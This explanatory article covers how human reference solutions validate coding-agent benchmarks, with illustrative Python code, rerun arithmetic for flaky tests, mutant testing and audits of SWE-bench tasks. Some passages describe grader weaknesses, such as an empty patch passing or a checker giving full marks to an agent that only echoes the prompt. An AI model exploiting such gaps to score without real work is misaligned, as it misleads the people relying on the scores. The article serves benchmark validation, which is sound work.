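# Human reference implementations in benchmarks for AI coding agents

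## What a human reference implementation is and what it is for

A benchmark for AI coding agents is a set of programming tasks and a program that grades the results. The agent is a language model with tools for reading files, editing them and running commands. It works on each task without help and submits code, which the grading program runs against a set of tests. For most tasks, the benchmark's makers also keep a reference solution, which is human-written code that solves the task or that they assume does. A reference solution that changes an existing codebase is usually called the gold patch or golden patch, and many papers use the word "oracle" for the same thing.

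People mainly use the reference solution while building the benchmark. For a score to mean anything, they need to check that the task can be solved in the environment provided and that the test results change when a solution is applied. The easiest way to check both is to run the reference solution through the grader. The agent is not supposed to have access to the reference solution, and in most current benchmarks the grader does not compare the agent's code with it.

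Human work can also be used to measure how hard the tasks are for people. This requires a human baseline, which is the measured result of people attempting the tasks under stated conditions of time, tools and information. A reference solution cannot serve as a baseline because it does not show how long it took to write or how many other people would have failed to write it.

### The parts of a task

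*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) is a repaired edition of a widely used set of software-engineering tasks. Each task has an instruction, made up of a problem statement, requirements and any new interfaces, and a container image, a packaged file system with the repository frozen at the commit just before the fix. It also has a reference patch, a hidden test patch that adds or changes test files, two lists naming the tests that count, and a verifier that applies the test patch, runs the tests and parses their output.

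Harbor, a framework for running agent benchmarks from the team behind the command-line benchmark Terminal-Bench, defines a task in its documentation as one instruction, one container environment and one test script. The reference solution is in a separate folder. A stand-in called the Oracle agent copies that folder into the container and runs the script inside it, so the reference solution goes through the same process as a real submission.

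Fail-to-pass tests fail on the frozen repository and pass once the gold patch is applied, so they check the requested change. Pass-to-pass tests pass both before and after the patch, so they check that existing behaviour still works. *SWT-Bench* (Mündler, Müller and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark for writing tests, uses a notation in which R is the repository, X is the gold patch and R∘X is the repository after applying it. A test s is fail-to-pass if exec(s, R) = F and exec(s, R∘X) = P, and pass-to-pass if both runs give P.

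The gold patch determines which tests go on which list, so the grader for all other submissions depends partly on it. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023), which established this format, required at least one fail-to-pass test per task. The median task has 51 further tests for existing behaviour.

The grader is everything that turns a submission into a verdict. Besides the tests, it includes the container, the installed dependencies, the time and memory limits, and the code that reads the test log. Any of these can determine the score by itself. Dan and colleagues found that in the original SWE-Bench Pro, the parser for a JavaScript test runner assigned tests in failing files to the wrong file and lost failures on 47 tasks.

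### One bug fix from submission to verdict

Take an invented example. A small Python library has a function that turns text such as "1h30m" into seconds. A user reports that "1h 30m", with a space, gives 3600 when it should give 5400. The cause is that the function reads only as far as the first space:

```python
UNITS = {"h": 3600, "m": 60, "s": 1}

def parse_duration(text):
    first = text.split()[0]
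    return sum(int(n) * UNITS[u]
               for n, u in re.findall(r"(\d+)([hms])", first))
```

The maintainer's fix removes the split and searches the whole text. The same change adds a test that "1h 30m" gives 5400. This test fails before the fix and passes after it, so it goes on the fail-to-pass list. Two older tests, which cover "1h30m" and "45s", go on the pass-to-pass list.

The agent gets the user's report and the repository without the new test. Suppose it leaves the split unchanged and inserts a line above it that deletes every space. When the agent stops, the benchmark's software saves the difference between the old and new files as a patch. The grader applies this patch to a clean copy of the frozen repository, adds the hidden test file and runs the three tests. A parser then looks up each test by name in the log. All three passed, so the task counts as resolved.

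This procedure gives no partial credit. *Characterizing the Failure Modes* follows it with the official SWE-bench service, where an incomplete fix, a fix that breaks something that worked before and a submission with no usable patch all count as failures.

The two fixes in the example give different results when the input has a tab instead of a space. The maintainer's returns 5400, and the agent's returns 3600. The existing tests can't show whether the agent's patch is correct, because none of them covers tabs. The answer depends on how one reads the user's instruction, since the user mentioned only a space.

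### Four kinds of human work

The role of the reference changed with HumanEval, a set of 164 hand-written Python problems released in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021). Each problem has a function signature, a description, a solution body and, on average, 7.7 tests. Until then, evaluators mostly compared a model's output with the text of the reference, either by exact match or with a word-overlap score called BLEU. Chen and colleagues objected that very many programs do the same thing as the reference without looking like it. They also found that incorrect programs often got higher BLEU scores than correct ones. HumanEval therefore uses tests to grade programs, and the solution body, called the "canonical solution", has no direct part in grading. *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026), a paper on Portuguese language models, still uses that term.

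Two years later, Jimenez and colleagues took their human code from project history instead of writing it. They collected about 90,000 pull requests (proposed code changes) from 12 popular Python repositories and kept the merged ones that resolved a reported issue and changed test files. They then ran the tests before and after each change. They dropped candidates that had installation or runtime errors, or that had no fail-to-pass test, which is a test that fails before the change and passes after it. That left 2,294 tasks. The human-written solution to each task, called the gold patch, edits 32.8 lines on average, in codebases that average 438,000 lines.

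Unlike code written for a benchmark, a historical merged patch has been accepted by the maintainers of a real project. This is evidence that the change was wanted and good enough to ship. It is weaker evidence that the patch is correct, and weaker still that the issue text contains enough information to reproduce it, since the patch's author may have drawn on discussions and habits that the issue leaves out. The patch and its tests also usually come from the same pull request, so a misunderstanding in one is likely to be in the other. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, adds that a human patch can contain unrelated changes or implement only one of several acceptable designs.

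A solution written for the benchmark shows that the task can be solved with the container and grader as shipped. In *ContractBench* (2026), which tests whether agents respect limits such as expiring tokens, each of the 33 tasks comes with a scripted solution that the validator had to accept before the task was added. Such a script doesn't show that someone without its author's knowledge could have solved the task, because an author who knows the expected output can write a script that prints it and passes. *SkillsBench* (2026) has a rule against roughly this. The reference must pass every check, and human reviewers then judge whether it matches the way an expert in the field would solve the task.

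The third kind is the blind re-implementation, a new solution written by an engineer who has seen only the instruction. Dan and colleagues required one before they released an edited instruction. If it passes the hidden tests, the instruction was sufficient for at least one competent engineer, and the tests accept code that was not derived from the reference. Another engineer might still interpret the instruction differently. A blind re-implementation also doesn't show whether the tests would catch a wrong solution, because the engineer is trying to write a correct one.

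Unlike a reference implementation, which is code, a timed human baseline is a measurement of how often and how fast people with a given background succeed under given conditions. It is poor evidence about the quality of the tests, because participants can fail from lack of skill, lack of time, or an overly strict test that rejects correct work, and a pass rate doesn't distinguish these causes.

### What makes a task valid

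Dan and colleagues call a task valid when its grader passes every solution that does what the instruction asks and fails everything else. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) sets much the same standard for agents that operate desktop and web software, requiring graders to accept every solution that the task statement allows and to verify each constraint in it.

No one can check this definition directly, because there are infinitely many possible submissions. Benchmark makers instead grade the reference solution, which should pass, and the empty patch, which changes nothing and should fail. Each can pass or fail, so there are four possible results.

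| Reference solution | Empty patch | What the result means |
|---|---|---|
| passes | fails | The intended result. At least one solution gets through, and the verdict depends on the submission. Every other submission remains unexamined. |
| passes | passes | The tests do not detect the requested change, or the grader passes everything. An agent can score by doing nothing. |
| fails | fails | There is no evidence that any submission can pass. Possible causes include a broken container, a missing dependency, a flaky test (one whose result can vary with the same code), or a faulty reference. |
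| fails | passes | Something is the wrong way round. If the frozen repository already contains the fix, for example, the old code passes and the gold patch no longer applies. |

Benchmark makers report that the reference solution passes and an empty submission fails on all or nearly all tasks. On the 642 tasks of SWE-Bench Pro V2, the reference patch always passes and the empty patch always fails. *Anchor* (2026), whose tasks run in business software, reports 300 out of 300 on both checks, although its reference is a stored optimal plan rather than code that a person wrote to fix something. In *CFAgentBench* (2026), a benchmark for construction finance, doing nothing scores zero on all forty tasks. Its makers also repeated the reference run five times to see whether the verdict stayed the same. Perfect figures are less impressive than they look because makers commonly repair or discard tasks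 that fail the checks, so passing them is usually a condition for including a task.

The requirement checks a grader on only two patches, the reference and the empty patch, so even an absurd grader can meet it. Suppose one grader accepts only a patch that is identical, character for character, to the gold patch, and another accepts any patch that changes at least one line. Both pass the reference and fail the empty patch, so both belong in the top row of the table. But in the duration example, the first would reject the agent's working fix, and the second would accept a patch that only adds a comment.

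An empty patch can also fail for a reason unrelated to the bug. *SWE-Factory* (2025), a system for building benchmark tasks automatically, gives an example from the Python library attrs. The gold patch adds a function called `to_bool`, and the updated test file imports it by name. On the old code the import fails and no tests can run, but with the patch all 21 run and pass. The paper calls this "error2pass". The difference proves only that the name was missing from the old code. A `to_bool` function that returned nonsense would also get past the import, and whether it then passed the tests would depend on assertions that never ran on the old code.

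### Deliberately broken copies, and an agent that only repeats the question

A third control addresses part of this gap by testing whether the grader detects a single fault introduced into a copy of the reference solution, called a mutant. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026), on agents that operate computers, combines this control with the other two in a single rule. A task is admissible only when the evaluator's score e satisfies e(s₀) = 0 for the starting state, e(s⁺) = 1 for the successful state, and e(sₖ⁻) < 1 for every deliberately altered state k. An evaluator that breaks the rule gets two rounds of repair before the task is discarded.

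La, Jo and colleagues (2026) carried out all three controls on a demanding set of tasks in *GameEngineBench*. They removed working features from nine existing Unreal Engine 5 game projects to create 110 C++ tasks. The reference solutions, derived from the original implementations, add a median of 389 lines. The hidden suites contain 1,114 tests, many of which start a full game session, some with several networked players.

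In two grading runs, the reference solutions passed 220 of 222 times. Both failures were first attempts at one test that is sensitive to machine load. The test passed both times when rerun on an idle machine, so the corrected count is 220 of 220. La and colleagues required the unfinished starting project to fail on the behaviours they had removed. A failure caused only by a bad fixture or an environment problem did not count.

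They then graded 567 mutants from 72 of the tasks, each with a single fault at one place. Some had an error inside one function, some acted at the wrong time, and some kept all the declarations but lost the behaviour behind them. The test suites rejected 550 of the mutants, or 97.0%. Of the 67 mutants with a fault in how the server and the players' machines share state, the suites caught 65, 51 of them only through tests that inspected a player's own copy of the game. The reference would pass with or without those tests, so a passing reference can't reveal that they are missing. Without them, 53 of the 67 mutants would pass instead of two.

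La and colleagues point out that the 97.0% is an upper bound for new bugs, because they had used the same mutants to find and repair weak tests. Language models helped draft the mutants, and the faults may not resemble the mistakes that agents make, so the researchers also examined real submissions. Of the 493 that passed every static check, unit test and integration test, 209 failed at least one test in a full game session. Two experts separately reviewed 195 graded submissions and upheld every verdict. Such a review can catch both incorrect submissions that passed and correct ones that failed. Mutants can't reveal the second kind of error, because they are all faulty versions of the same reference and can't be used to check whether the tests accept a correct solution with a different design.

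Jarmak describes a fourth control that takes almost no effort, which is to submit the output of a null agent that only repeats each instruction. When Jarmak did this in an audit of a large enterprise benchmark, some verifiers gave the output credit, and one gave it full marks because its checker searched for words that were already in the prompt. On a bug fix graded by running tests, an echo would probably do no better than an empty patch. The echo is more useful where a grader searches text or a model reads the answer, because an empty submission fails there too easily to prove much.

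A task can still be faulty in three ways despite these controls. First, the reference solution may fail its own tests. Mündler and colleagues found that in 311 of the 2,294 SWE-bench tasks the golden patch either could not run without errors or did not reliably pass. Second, a correct alternative may fail. Dan and colleagues recorded this as the main defect in 141 of the 731 original SWE-Bench Pro tasks, where a test depended on behaviour, names or files absent from the instruction. A reference patch that already has those details will pass without exposing the gap. Third, a wrong solution may pass. In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) generated new tests for patches that SWE-bench had accepted and found that 29.6% behaved differently from the gold patch. Some of these differences will arise because the instruction leaves the answer open,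 as with the tab in the duration example, and others are plain bugs.

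## When the reference solution fails its own hidden tests

An agent's patch can fail the hidden tests because the patch is wrong or because the grader is. A failure of the reference solution is easier to interpret, since the benchmark's makers already have reason to believe that the code works. The fault then lies in the task. Either the grader rejects correct code, and could reject an agent's correct patch too, or the makers built the task around a faulty solution.

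Reference solutions sometimes fail their own hidden tests even in benchmarks that admit only tasks whose reference passes. The makers may have run the reference once, on one machine, with the package versions available that day. Later users run the same code under somewhat different conditions.

Running the reference solution repeatedly helps narrow down why it fails. If it fails ten times out of ten from the same container image, the cause is probably something fixed, such as a missing package, a parser that misreads the log or an error in the reference. If it fails only three times, the cause is probably something that changes from run to run, such as thread timing or a remote server. If all ten runs pass on one machine and all ten fail on another, the test depends on something that differs between the machines.

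### What makes known-good code fail

Some programs behave differently from one run to the next on the same input, because threads finish in a different order, a hash table lists its contents in a different order, or a random number generator starts from a different seed. A test that expects one particular outcome will then sometimes fail even though the code hasn't changed.

Tests that use the network also depend on machines outside the container. Mündler and colleagues found that requests in some tests of the web framework Django sometimes returned an internal server error, even though the patch had not changed the code involved. Ding, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations*, found two tasks from the documentation tool Sphinx whose required tests fetch an outside web address, so no patch can pass them in a container without a connection. Test results can also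 depend on timing. When the same researchers repeated their runs on a second machine, some of the verdicts that changed came from Django tests that check whether a cached item expires on time.

A grader can also fail for reasons unrelated to the patch under test, such as running out of processor time or memory. In the original SWE-Bench Pro, the verifier for Go projects tested the whole repository, although only some packages contained tests that counted. Dan and colleagues restricted it to those packages on 253 tasks, which removed out-of-memory failures and timeouts. For Python projects, a tool that spreads tests over several processes started up to 128 workers on small test files, then crashed with a message that no tests had run. Dan and colleagues capped it at four workers on 239 tasks and made the same change in Ansible's test tool on 83.

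If an image's build recipe does not pin every package to a specific version, each rebuild can produce a different environment. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) describes a task from the astronomy library Astropy that was flaky on some machines but not others. SWE-bench's developers could reproduce the flakiness, but Brown and colleagues could not. The paper tentatively attributes the problem to unpinned dependencies. Small differences in files can also make a reference solution fail. Dan and colleagues had to restore Windows-style line endings in a stored file that tests read as input, because the reference patch failed without them.

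Sometimes the tests pass but the parser misreports the result. The JavaScript parser that misassigned failures in SWE-Bench Pro also cut off test titles at the first opening parenthesis, so two tests called "parse (short)" and "parse (long)" would both have become "parse". Parsers can also stop working when the surrounding software changes. Ding and colleagues fed 6,006 archived test logs to a newer version of SWE-bench's grader, and it found no usable test output in any of them because the old logs lacked the markers it requires around the output. After they added the markers, every verdict matched the old grader's.

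The last possibility is that the reference itself is wrong. Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, extended HumanEval with about 80 times as many tests and found defects in 18 of its 164 canonical solutions. One of these checks whether a date is valid, using three conditions like these:

```python
if month in [1,3,5,7,8,10,12] and day < 1 or day > 31:
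    return False
if month in [4,6,9,11] and day < 1 or day > 30:
    return False
if month == 2 and day < 1 or day > 29:
    return False
```

Python evaluates `and` before `or`, so the third condition rejects any day above 29 in any month, including 31 December. A pair of parentheses in each condition would fix it. The solution had passed HumanEval's original tests, so those tests can't have included a valid date after the 29th. Errors like this are usually found only when someone else adds tests or writes a second solution.

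If a benchmark stores several correct solutions for each problem, running all of them is a stronger check than running one. CodeContests, a collection of competitive programming problems, stores several. Brown and colleagues ran its listed solutions on the 122 test problems that had any in Python, and on 35 of them at least one solution labeled correct failed. They trace such failures to the tests. Some problems allow several correct outputs for an input, but the test accepts only one. Other tests came from a program that altered existing inputs, and some of the altered inputs break the problem's rules, for example by giving zero where the description promises a positive integer. Correct programs can handle such inputs differently. A single reference solution that happened to produce the expected output would have passed, and the fault would have gone unnoticed.

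### How many reruns it takes

Most benchmark makers look for flaky tests by running the reference several times, but this is less likely to catch tests that rarely fail. If a correct solution fails each run independently with probability p, the chance that all n runs pass and the problem goes unnoticed is (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Chance of failure per run | Goes unnoticed in 3 runs | Goes unnoticed in 5 runs | Runs needed to bring that chance below 5% |
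|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12.5% | 3.1% | 5 |
| 20% | 51% | 33% | 14 |
| 5% | 86% | 77% | 59 |
| 1% | 97% | 95% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 99.7% | 99.5% | 2,995 |

The last column is close to 3 divided by p, which is easier to remember than the formula. Three runs are enough for a test that fails half the time but nearly useless for one that fails once in twenty runs. If a benchmark had 20 tasks with tests of the second kind, running every reference three times would expose about three of them on average, and the other 17 would be released with no recorded failures.

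A reference solution that fails with probability p on each run passes three runs in a row with probability (1 − p)³, which equals 0.05 when p is about 63%. Three passes out of three therefore rule out, with 95% confidence, only failure rates above 63%.

Grading the reference 59 times on every task needs no language model. SWE-Bench Pro V2 has 642 tasks, so this would take almost 38,000 runs. Ding and colleagues needed 94 container-hours for 5,997 runs on the first version of that benchmark. At that pace, the job would take about 600 container-hours, or roughly a day on a machine that runs 24 containers at once, as theirs did. A benchmark maker could reasonably do that, but might decide against extending the check to failure rates of 1%, which would take about five days.

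Small failure rates matter because a task usually counts as solved only if every listed test passes. If each of m tests fails independently with probability q, a correct patch fails with probability 1 − (1 − q)ᵐ. With 200 tests that each fail once in a thousand runs, that probability is 18%. In 59 runs, any particular test has a 94% chance of never failing, but the suite as a whole would almost certainly fail at least once. It therefore makes sense to look first at the verdict for the task and only then at individual tests.

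The formula assumes that failures are independent, which is a strong assumption. If one unavailable server makes 50 tests fail together, those tests behave like a single test, and the patch's failure rate stays well below what the formula gives. Runs on the same machine on the same afternoon also share any conditions peculiar to that machine and time, so they provide less evidence than the same number of independent runs.

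### The first reruns of SWE-bench

In 2024, Mündler and colleagues turned SWE-bench into a benchmark for writing tests. They ran every model-written test on the fixed code, so they needed gold patches that pass reliably. They excluded the 311 tasks (13.6%) whose gold patches did not pass reliably.

Besides the server errors in Django, they list two main reasons for the failures. In Sphinx tasks, the tool that sets up the test environment blocked the tests from calling certain external programs. In tasks from the algebra library SymPy, slow tests exceeded the time limit. A setup error like the one in Sphinx can make every run fail, while the server errors are intermittent. The 13.6% therefore includes every reference that this setup could not grade reliably, and flaky tests account for only an unknown part of it. A different setup might have recovered some of the tasks.

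Brown and colleagues looked at flakiness more directly while studying what happens when a model gets many attempts at the same problem. On SWE-bench Lite, a 300-task subset in which the fix touches only one file, the share of tasks with at least one passing attempt rose from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250.

Flaky tests are a particular problem for this measure because it counts a task as solved if any of 250 attempts passes. With a single attempt, a flaky test mostly lowers the score by rejecting correct patches, but over many attempts it can also raise the score by letting a faulty patch pass by chance. If a faulty patch passes one grading in ten, the chance that at least one of 20 such patches passes is 88%.

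When the researchers graded the same patches repeatedly, 34 of the 300 tasks (11.3%) sometimes produced different verdicts on identical code. Of these, 25 came from Django, and the gold patch itself sometimes failed on 30. For their main results, the researchers ran the tests on each patch for these tasks 11 times and took the majority verdict. The trend was the same when they excluded the 34 tasks, so flakiness does not explain the gain from repeated attempts. It could still affect a comparison between two systems whose scores differ by a few points.

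### A flicker that the reference never shows

That leaves four tasks on which the researchers saw inconsistent verdicts only for solutions other than the gold patch. Brown and colleagues use two tasks that involve Python sets, which have no fixed order, to explain how this can happen. The gold patches sort the items and pass every time, but some of the models' patches don't sort them and pass only on some runs.

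The duration library from the earlier example can show the mechanism. Suppose it needs a new function that lists the units in a text:

```python
def units_used(text):              # reference
    found = set(re.findall(r"[hms]", text))
    return ", ".join(sorted(found))

def units_used(text):              # agent
    found = set(re.findall(r"[hms]", text))
    return ", ".join(found)
```

The hidden test checks that "1h30m" gives "h, m". By default, Python hashes strings differently each time it starts, which can change the order of a set of strings. The agent's function relies on that order, so it returns "h, m" in about half of all runs and "m, h" in the rest. The reference returns "h, m" every time.

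The reference will pass every time, even if it is rerun a thousand times. The arithmetic in the previous section still holds, but the failure probability p is zero for the reference and about one half for the agent's patch. Flakiness depends on both the test and the solution, so rerunning one solution can't show that a test is stable for all of them.

Whether the agent's patch should pass depends on the instruction. If the instruction required alphabetical order, the patch is wrong, even though it passes by luck half the time. If the instruction didn't specify an order, the patch is fine and the test is too strict. Rerunning the test can reveal the inconsistent results, but someone has to read the instruction to determine whether the patch or the test is at fault.

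Benchmark makers can look for these cases by rerunning patches that have already passed at least once, preferably from several models. For cases involving sets, they can also start Python with a different hash seed for each run. Rerunning the reference remains a good first step, because by Brown and colleagues' count, enough reruns could expose 30 of the 34 flaky tasks.

### Reruns of an archive in 2026

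Ding and colleagues carried out a much larger exercise of this kind in 2026. They used data from the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that modifies its own code and keeps versions according to their test scores, so unstable test verdicts might have led it to keep the wrong ones. Its developers had published an archive of 6,006 evaluations of 245 agent versions on 200 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a subset of SWE-bench that human reviewers had screened.

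The researchers selected 1,929 evaluations, including all those of the main candidates for best version, and graded each saved patch six times. They ran three of the six gradings with four processors and three with a quarter of one processor, to imitate an overloaded machine. All 11,574 runs finished without timeouts or memory failures.

Only two of the 1,929 evaluations gave mixed verdicts in the normal runs, and both concerned the same Sphinx task. Those two were also the only ones whose majority verdict changed when processor time was scarce. This is far below the 11.3% that Brown and colleagues reported, but their figure counts tasks rather than patches. Human reviewers had already screened the 200 tasks, and the new study covered only three code projects. Three normal runs per patch would also miss most tests that flake only rarely.

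Having several patches per task partly makes up for that. Flakes show up mostly on patches that would otherwise pass, and the archive had recorded 769 of the selected evaluations as passes. Running each of these six times gives about 4,600 runs, or 23 per task on average. If a task's tests failed any correct patch in one run out of twenty, 23 runs would reveal this about 69% of the time. So frequent flakes are unlikely on most of these tasks, but the study can't rule out occasional ones.

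The comparison with the archive turned up more discrepancies, with all six reruns contradicting the recorded verdict in 23 evaluations (1.2%). Nine came from the two Sphinx tasks that need an outside web address. The archive's makers had graded with a network connection, which the reruns lacked. Another seven came from an Astropy task. The archived runs had never reported a pass for one entry on its list of required tests, and the maintainers of one copy of the dataset had since removed that entry. The remaining seven came from one Django task, where the archive recorded failures but every rerun passed. The researchers could not find the reason.

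A co-author then repeated all the runs on a second machine. The seven Django evaluations had passed all 42 runs on the first machine but failed all 42 on the second, with database errors that matched the ones in the archive. If the runs were independent, the 42 straight passes would put the failure rate below 7% with 95% confidence, yet the observed rate on the second machine was 100%. Repeating runs on one machine measures how much verdicts vary on that machine, so a check for portability needs at least one other.

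The researchers also tried container images that SWE-bench's maintainers had rebuilt. On the same machine, 16 majority verdicts (0.8%) differed between the old and new images. Eight of them came from Astropy, where every run on the old images failed and every run on the new ones passed. The two sets of images had different versions of the test runner, pytest, and the old logs contained errors from the test suite. The test runner is therefore a plausible cause, but the researchers didn't test this by changing pytest alone.

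None of this changed the decisions that the study examined. The best agent version remained the best, and the full system still ranked ahead of two reduced variants. But the best version's lead was wide. It had solved 100 of the 200 tasks and the runner-up 87, so at least 13 verdicts would have had to change to close the gap. The two highest-ranked variants were closer, and seven changes in the right places would have brought them level, fewer than the 23 disagreements with the archive. But 22 of those disagreements fell on versions of the full system, and for the best version they cancelled out. The ranking therefore held partly because of where the disagreements happened to fall. The same amount of noise could decide the order of two agents one point apart on a leaderboard. The study also left the agent's search history fixed, so it can't show what would have happened if a different verdict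 early on had led the system to keep a different version.

### When the control run failed

The same paper contains a case in which a failing reference prevented a wrong conclusion. In an extension of a separate study, the researchers used 63 Go tasks from SWE-Bench Pro to test whether cutting off the grader's network access would make it reject patches that had passed before. They ran each patch three times with imitated network access and three times offline. They also ran the reference patch in both setups as a control, and rules fixed in advance required it to pass all three runs with imitated access.

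On two tasks, both from the remote-access software Teleport, a previously accepted patch failed one of its three offline runs. On one of these tasks, the reference had also failed once, in the setup that had everything it needed. All three logs showed the same crash, in a part of Teleport that sends periodic status signals. The missing network therefore could not be the only cause of the crash, and may not have contributed at all. Following their own rules, the researchers declared the extension inconclusive and neither dropped the task nor repeated the run.

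The researchers caught the crash in their control runs partly by luck. If it occurs in one run in twenty, all three control runs would pass 86% of the time. The researchers would then have had two offline failures and no control failures, and would naturally have concluded that the offline setting rejects good patches. Ding and colleagues now recommend running the reference a fixed number of times before any comparison, to remove tasks with known flakes. They add that this screening changes which tasks the result covers, and that any later failure should still count against the study.

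### Dropping tests, dropping tasks, voting and repairing

Once a benchmark's makers know that a reference fails, they have several ways to respond, and each gives up something different.

The easiest response is to remove the failing test, which *ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) does when building its tasks. The benchmark gives an agent a compiled program and its documentation, and asks for new source code that behaves the same way. The reference is the original, human-written program. Each of the 200 tasks uses a different program, ranging from small command-line tools to the video software FFmpeg. A language model explores each program, writes tests that record what it does, and revises any test that the original fails. The benchmark excludes any test that still doesn't pass consistently on the original.

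Such a rule matters more for this benchmark than for most. The median task has 770 tests, and an agent solves it only by passing all of them. If the original program independently failed each test in one run out of a thousand, it would fail the task 54% of the time.

Removing a test that the reference solution fails loses little when the model predicted the wrong output. But sometimes the output varies between runs because it contains a time stamp or depends on the order in which threads finish, and removing the test also removes the check on that behaviour. Over many tasks, this would shift the benchmark towards behaviour that is easy to reproduce and away from timing, concurrency and networking, where real software often breaks.

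Line coverage, the share of a program's lines that the tests execute, gives some idea of how thorough the remaining tests are. In a sample of 100 projects, Yang and colleagues found that their generated tests covered 79.7% of lines on average, against 56.8% for the projects' own tests. Many of the projects' own tests were unit tests, which check small pieces of code in isolation. For 12 projects with tests of the whole program, the generated tests covered slightly less than the projects' own, 62.2% against 66.1%. The gap was larger for FFmpeg (46.7% against 59.0%) and the typesetting program Typst (65.7% against 85.1%). So the generated suites are not thin overall, though some projects have large gaps. These figures don't compare coverage before and after the removals, so they can't show how much of any gap comes from dropped tests.

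Coverage can also stay the same when a check disappears. Suppose two tests run the code that saves a file, but only one checks that a second process can read the file immediately. If that test is flaky and someone removes it, the other still runs every line. The deliberately broken copies described earlier are better at showing this kind of loss, because a benchmark maker who removes a test could rerun them and see which ones now pass. In GameEngineBench, many of the planted faults were caught only by tests that inspect a networked player's own copy of the game, and tests of that kind can be flaky in many ways.

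Dropping the whole task avoids weakening its tests. Dan and colleagues did this with 16 SWE-Bench Pro tasks whose list of required tests named an entire file instead of individual tests. On such a task, any flaky or unrelated failure in the file would fail a correct patch. Their rule against editing tests to make tasks work left them little choice. Dropping tasks makes the benchmark smaller and changes its composition. Most of the 34 flaky tasks that Brown and colleagues removed were from Django. If flakiness is more common in code that deals with networks and timing, removing flaky tasks also makes such code rarer in the benchmark.

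Running a flaky test several times and taking the majority result lets a benchmark keep both the test and the task. If a correct patch fails 5% of its runs, the majority of three runs is wrong 0.7% of the time, and the majority of 11 is wrong about six times in a million. The improvement shrinks quickly as the failure rate approaches 50%. At 40%, a majority of 11 still rejects a correct patch about a quarter of the time. Above 50%, adding runs makes a wrong result more likely.

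Voting can also hide a real bug. If an agent's patch has a bug that shows in three runs out of ten, it passes a majority vote over 11 runs 92% of the time, compared with 70% for a single run. Whether that is acceptable depends on whether the variation comes from the environment or from the patch. A lenient retry rule raises the same problem during validation. Ding and colleagues mention a training pipeline that retries a failed reference run up to ten times. If one pass is enough, a reference that fails four runs out of five passes at least once in ten tries 89% of the time, and the task enters the training set with a grader that rejects most correct work.

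Voting does not correct faults that are the same in every run. The seven Django evaluations, for example, would have passed every run on one machine and failed every run on the other.

Repairing the environment is the only one of these measures that removes the cause while leaving the task and its tests intact. The worker limits and narrower test runs in SWE-Bench Pro V2 are examples. Narrowing a run to the relevant packages does not weaken the grader, provided the run still includes every required test. On three tasks, Dan and colleagues had to correct a narrowed run that left out the packages containing the required tests. Repairs also take skilled people's time, and each one creates an environment that nobody has checked yet. The 16 verdicts that changed with SWE-bench's rebuilt images are a reason to rerun both the reference and a set of saved patches after every rebuild.

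Any of these changes can make old and new scores incomparable unless the benchmark has a version number and people report it. For example, one public copy of SWE-bench Verified no longer lists the disputed test for the Astropy task from the archive study, but the copy that the Darwin Gödel Machine's code downloads still does. Two people can therefore grade the same seven patches with the same software and get opposite verdicts.

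## When the reference passes but other correct solutions fail

Rerunning the reference solution tests the grader with only one piece of code. In benchmarks built from project history, whoever wrote that code usually submitted the tests with it and would have adjusted both until they agreed. The reference will therefore almost certainly pass, even if the tests unfairly reject other solutions.

Suppose a task's tests are equally likely to accept every correct solution or to reject half of them. The reference passes either way, so its pass doesn't change these odds. A correct solution by someone who has never seen the reference would always pass if the tests accept every correct solution, but only half the time if they don't. One such pass therefore lowers the probability that the tests reject correct solutions from 50% to 33%, and five lower it to 3%.

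### Details that the instruction omits or gets wrong

An over-strict test rejects correct solutions because it requires details that the instruction doesn't state. These details are often incidental choices in the reference solution. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), an audit by OpenAI, describes a task from the code checker pylint in which the user wants type hints to appear in pylint's class diagrams. The original fix added a function called `get_annotation`, and the hidden test file imports it by name, although the issue never mentions it. An agent that puts the same logic in a function with another name fails with an import error before any test runs.

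*Arctic-SWE* (2026), a paper on training coding agents, describes a similar case. A user reports that a program's help text leaves out one option. In the old code, `usage()` prints the help text and returns nothing, but the hidden test looks for the option in the string that `usage()` returns. The reference passes because it also changed `usage()` to return the text. A model that the researchers used to probe the tests added the option to the printed text and confirmed that it appeared in the help output, but reported that its fix scored zero.

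Tests can also require behaviour that the instruction never requests. One pull request to SymPy, the algebra library, fixed three issues with the function `nthroot_mod`. The benchmark's instruction describes only one of them, but the tests cover all three. In OpenAI's runs, models often fixed the described issue but failed the tests for the other two.

When the instruction contradicts the tests, following it carefully makes things worse. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, published in July 2026, describes a SWE-Bench Pro task about turning table-of-contents entries into Markdown text. The instruction specifies the spacing down to the character and gives examples. Here each dot stands for a leading space:

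```
example in the instruction:   ·| Chapter 1 | 1
required by the hidden test:  ··| Chapter 1 | 1
```

A reference may output an extra space because of how it builds a line. Code that writes a space after the heading marks and then joins label, title and page number with " | " produces two spaces whenever the label is empty. If the tests record that output, an agent that copies the format exactly fails by one character. The reference passes, so running it doesn't reveal the problem.

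Dan and colleagues found a similar conflict in a SWE-Bench Pro task from the vulnerability scanner vuls, in which agents must add code to list the applications installed on a Mac. The hidden test includes an application in a folder called `Sample.app` whose name fields can't be read, and the result must be "Sample" to pass. The reference produces this name by cutting `.app` and everything after it from the file path. The original instruction didn't mention removing the suffix, and it said to keep names exactly as the system returned them. Two of the four agent setups that the researchers ran used the full folder name, "Sample.app". None of the runs on the original version passed.

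### OpenAI's two audits

OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 partly to remove such tasks. Three engineers reviewed each of 1,699 SWE-bench problems, and OpenAI kept 500. By early 2026, the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the tasks. It selected the 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers independently reviewed each one, and another team checked every issue they raised.

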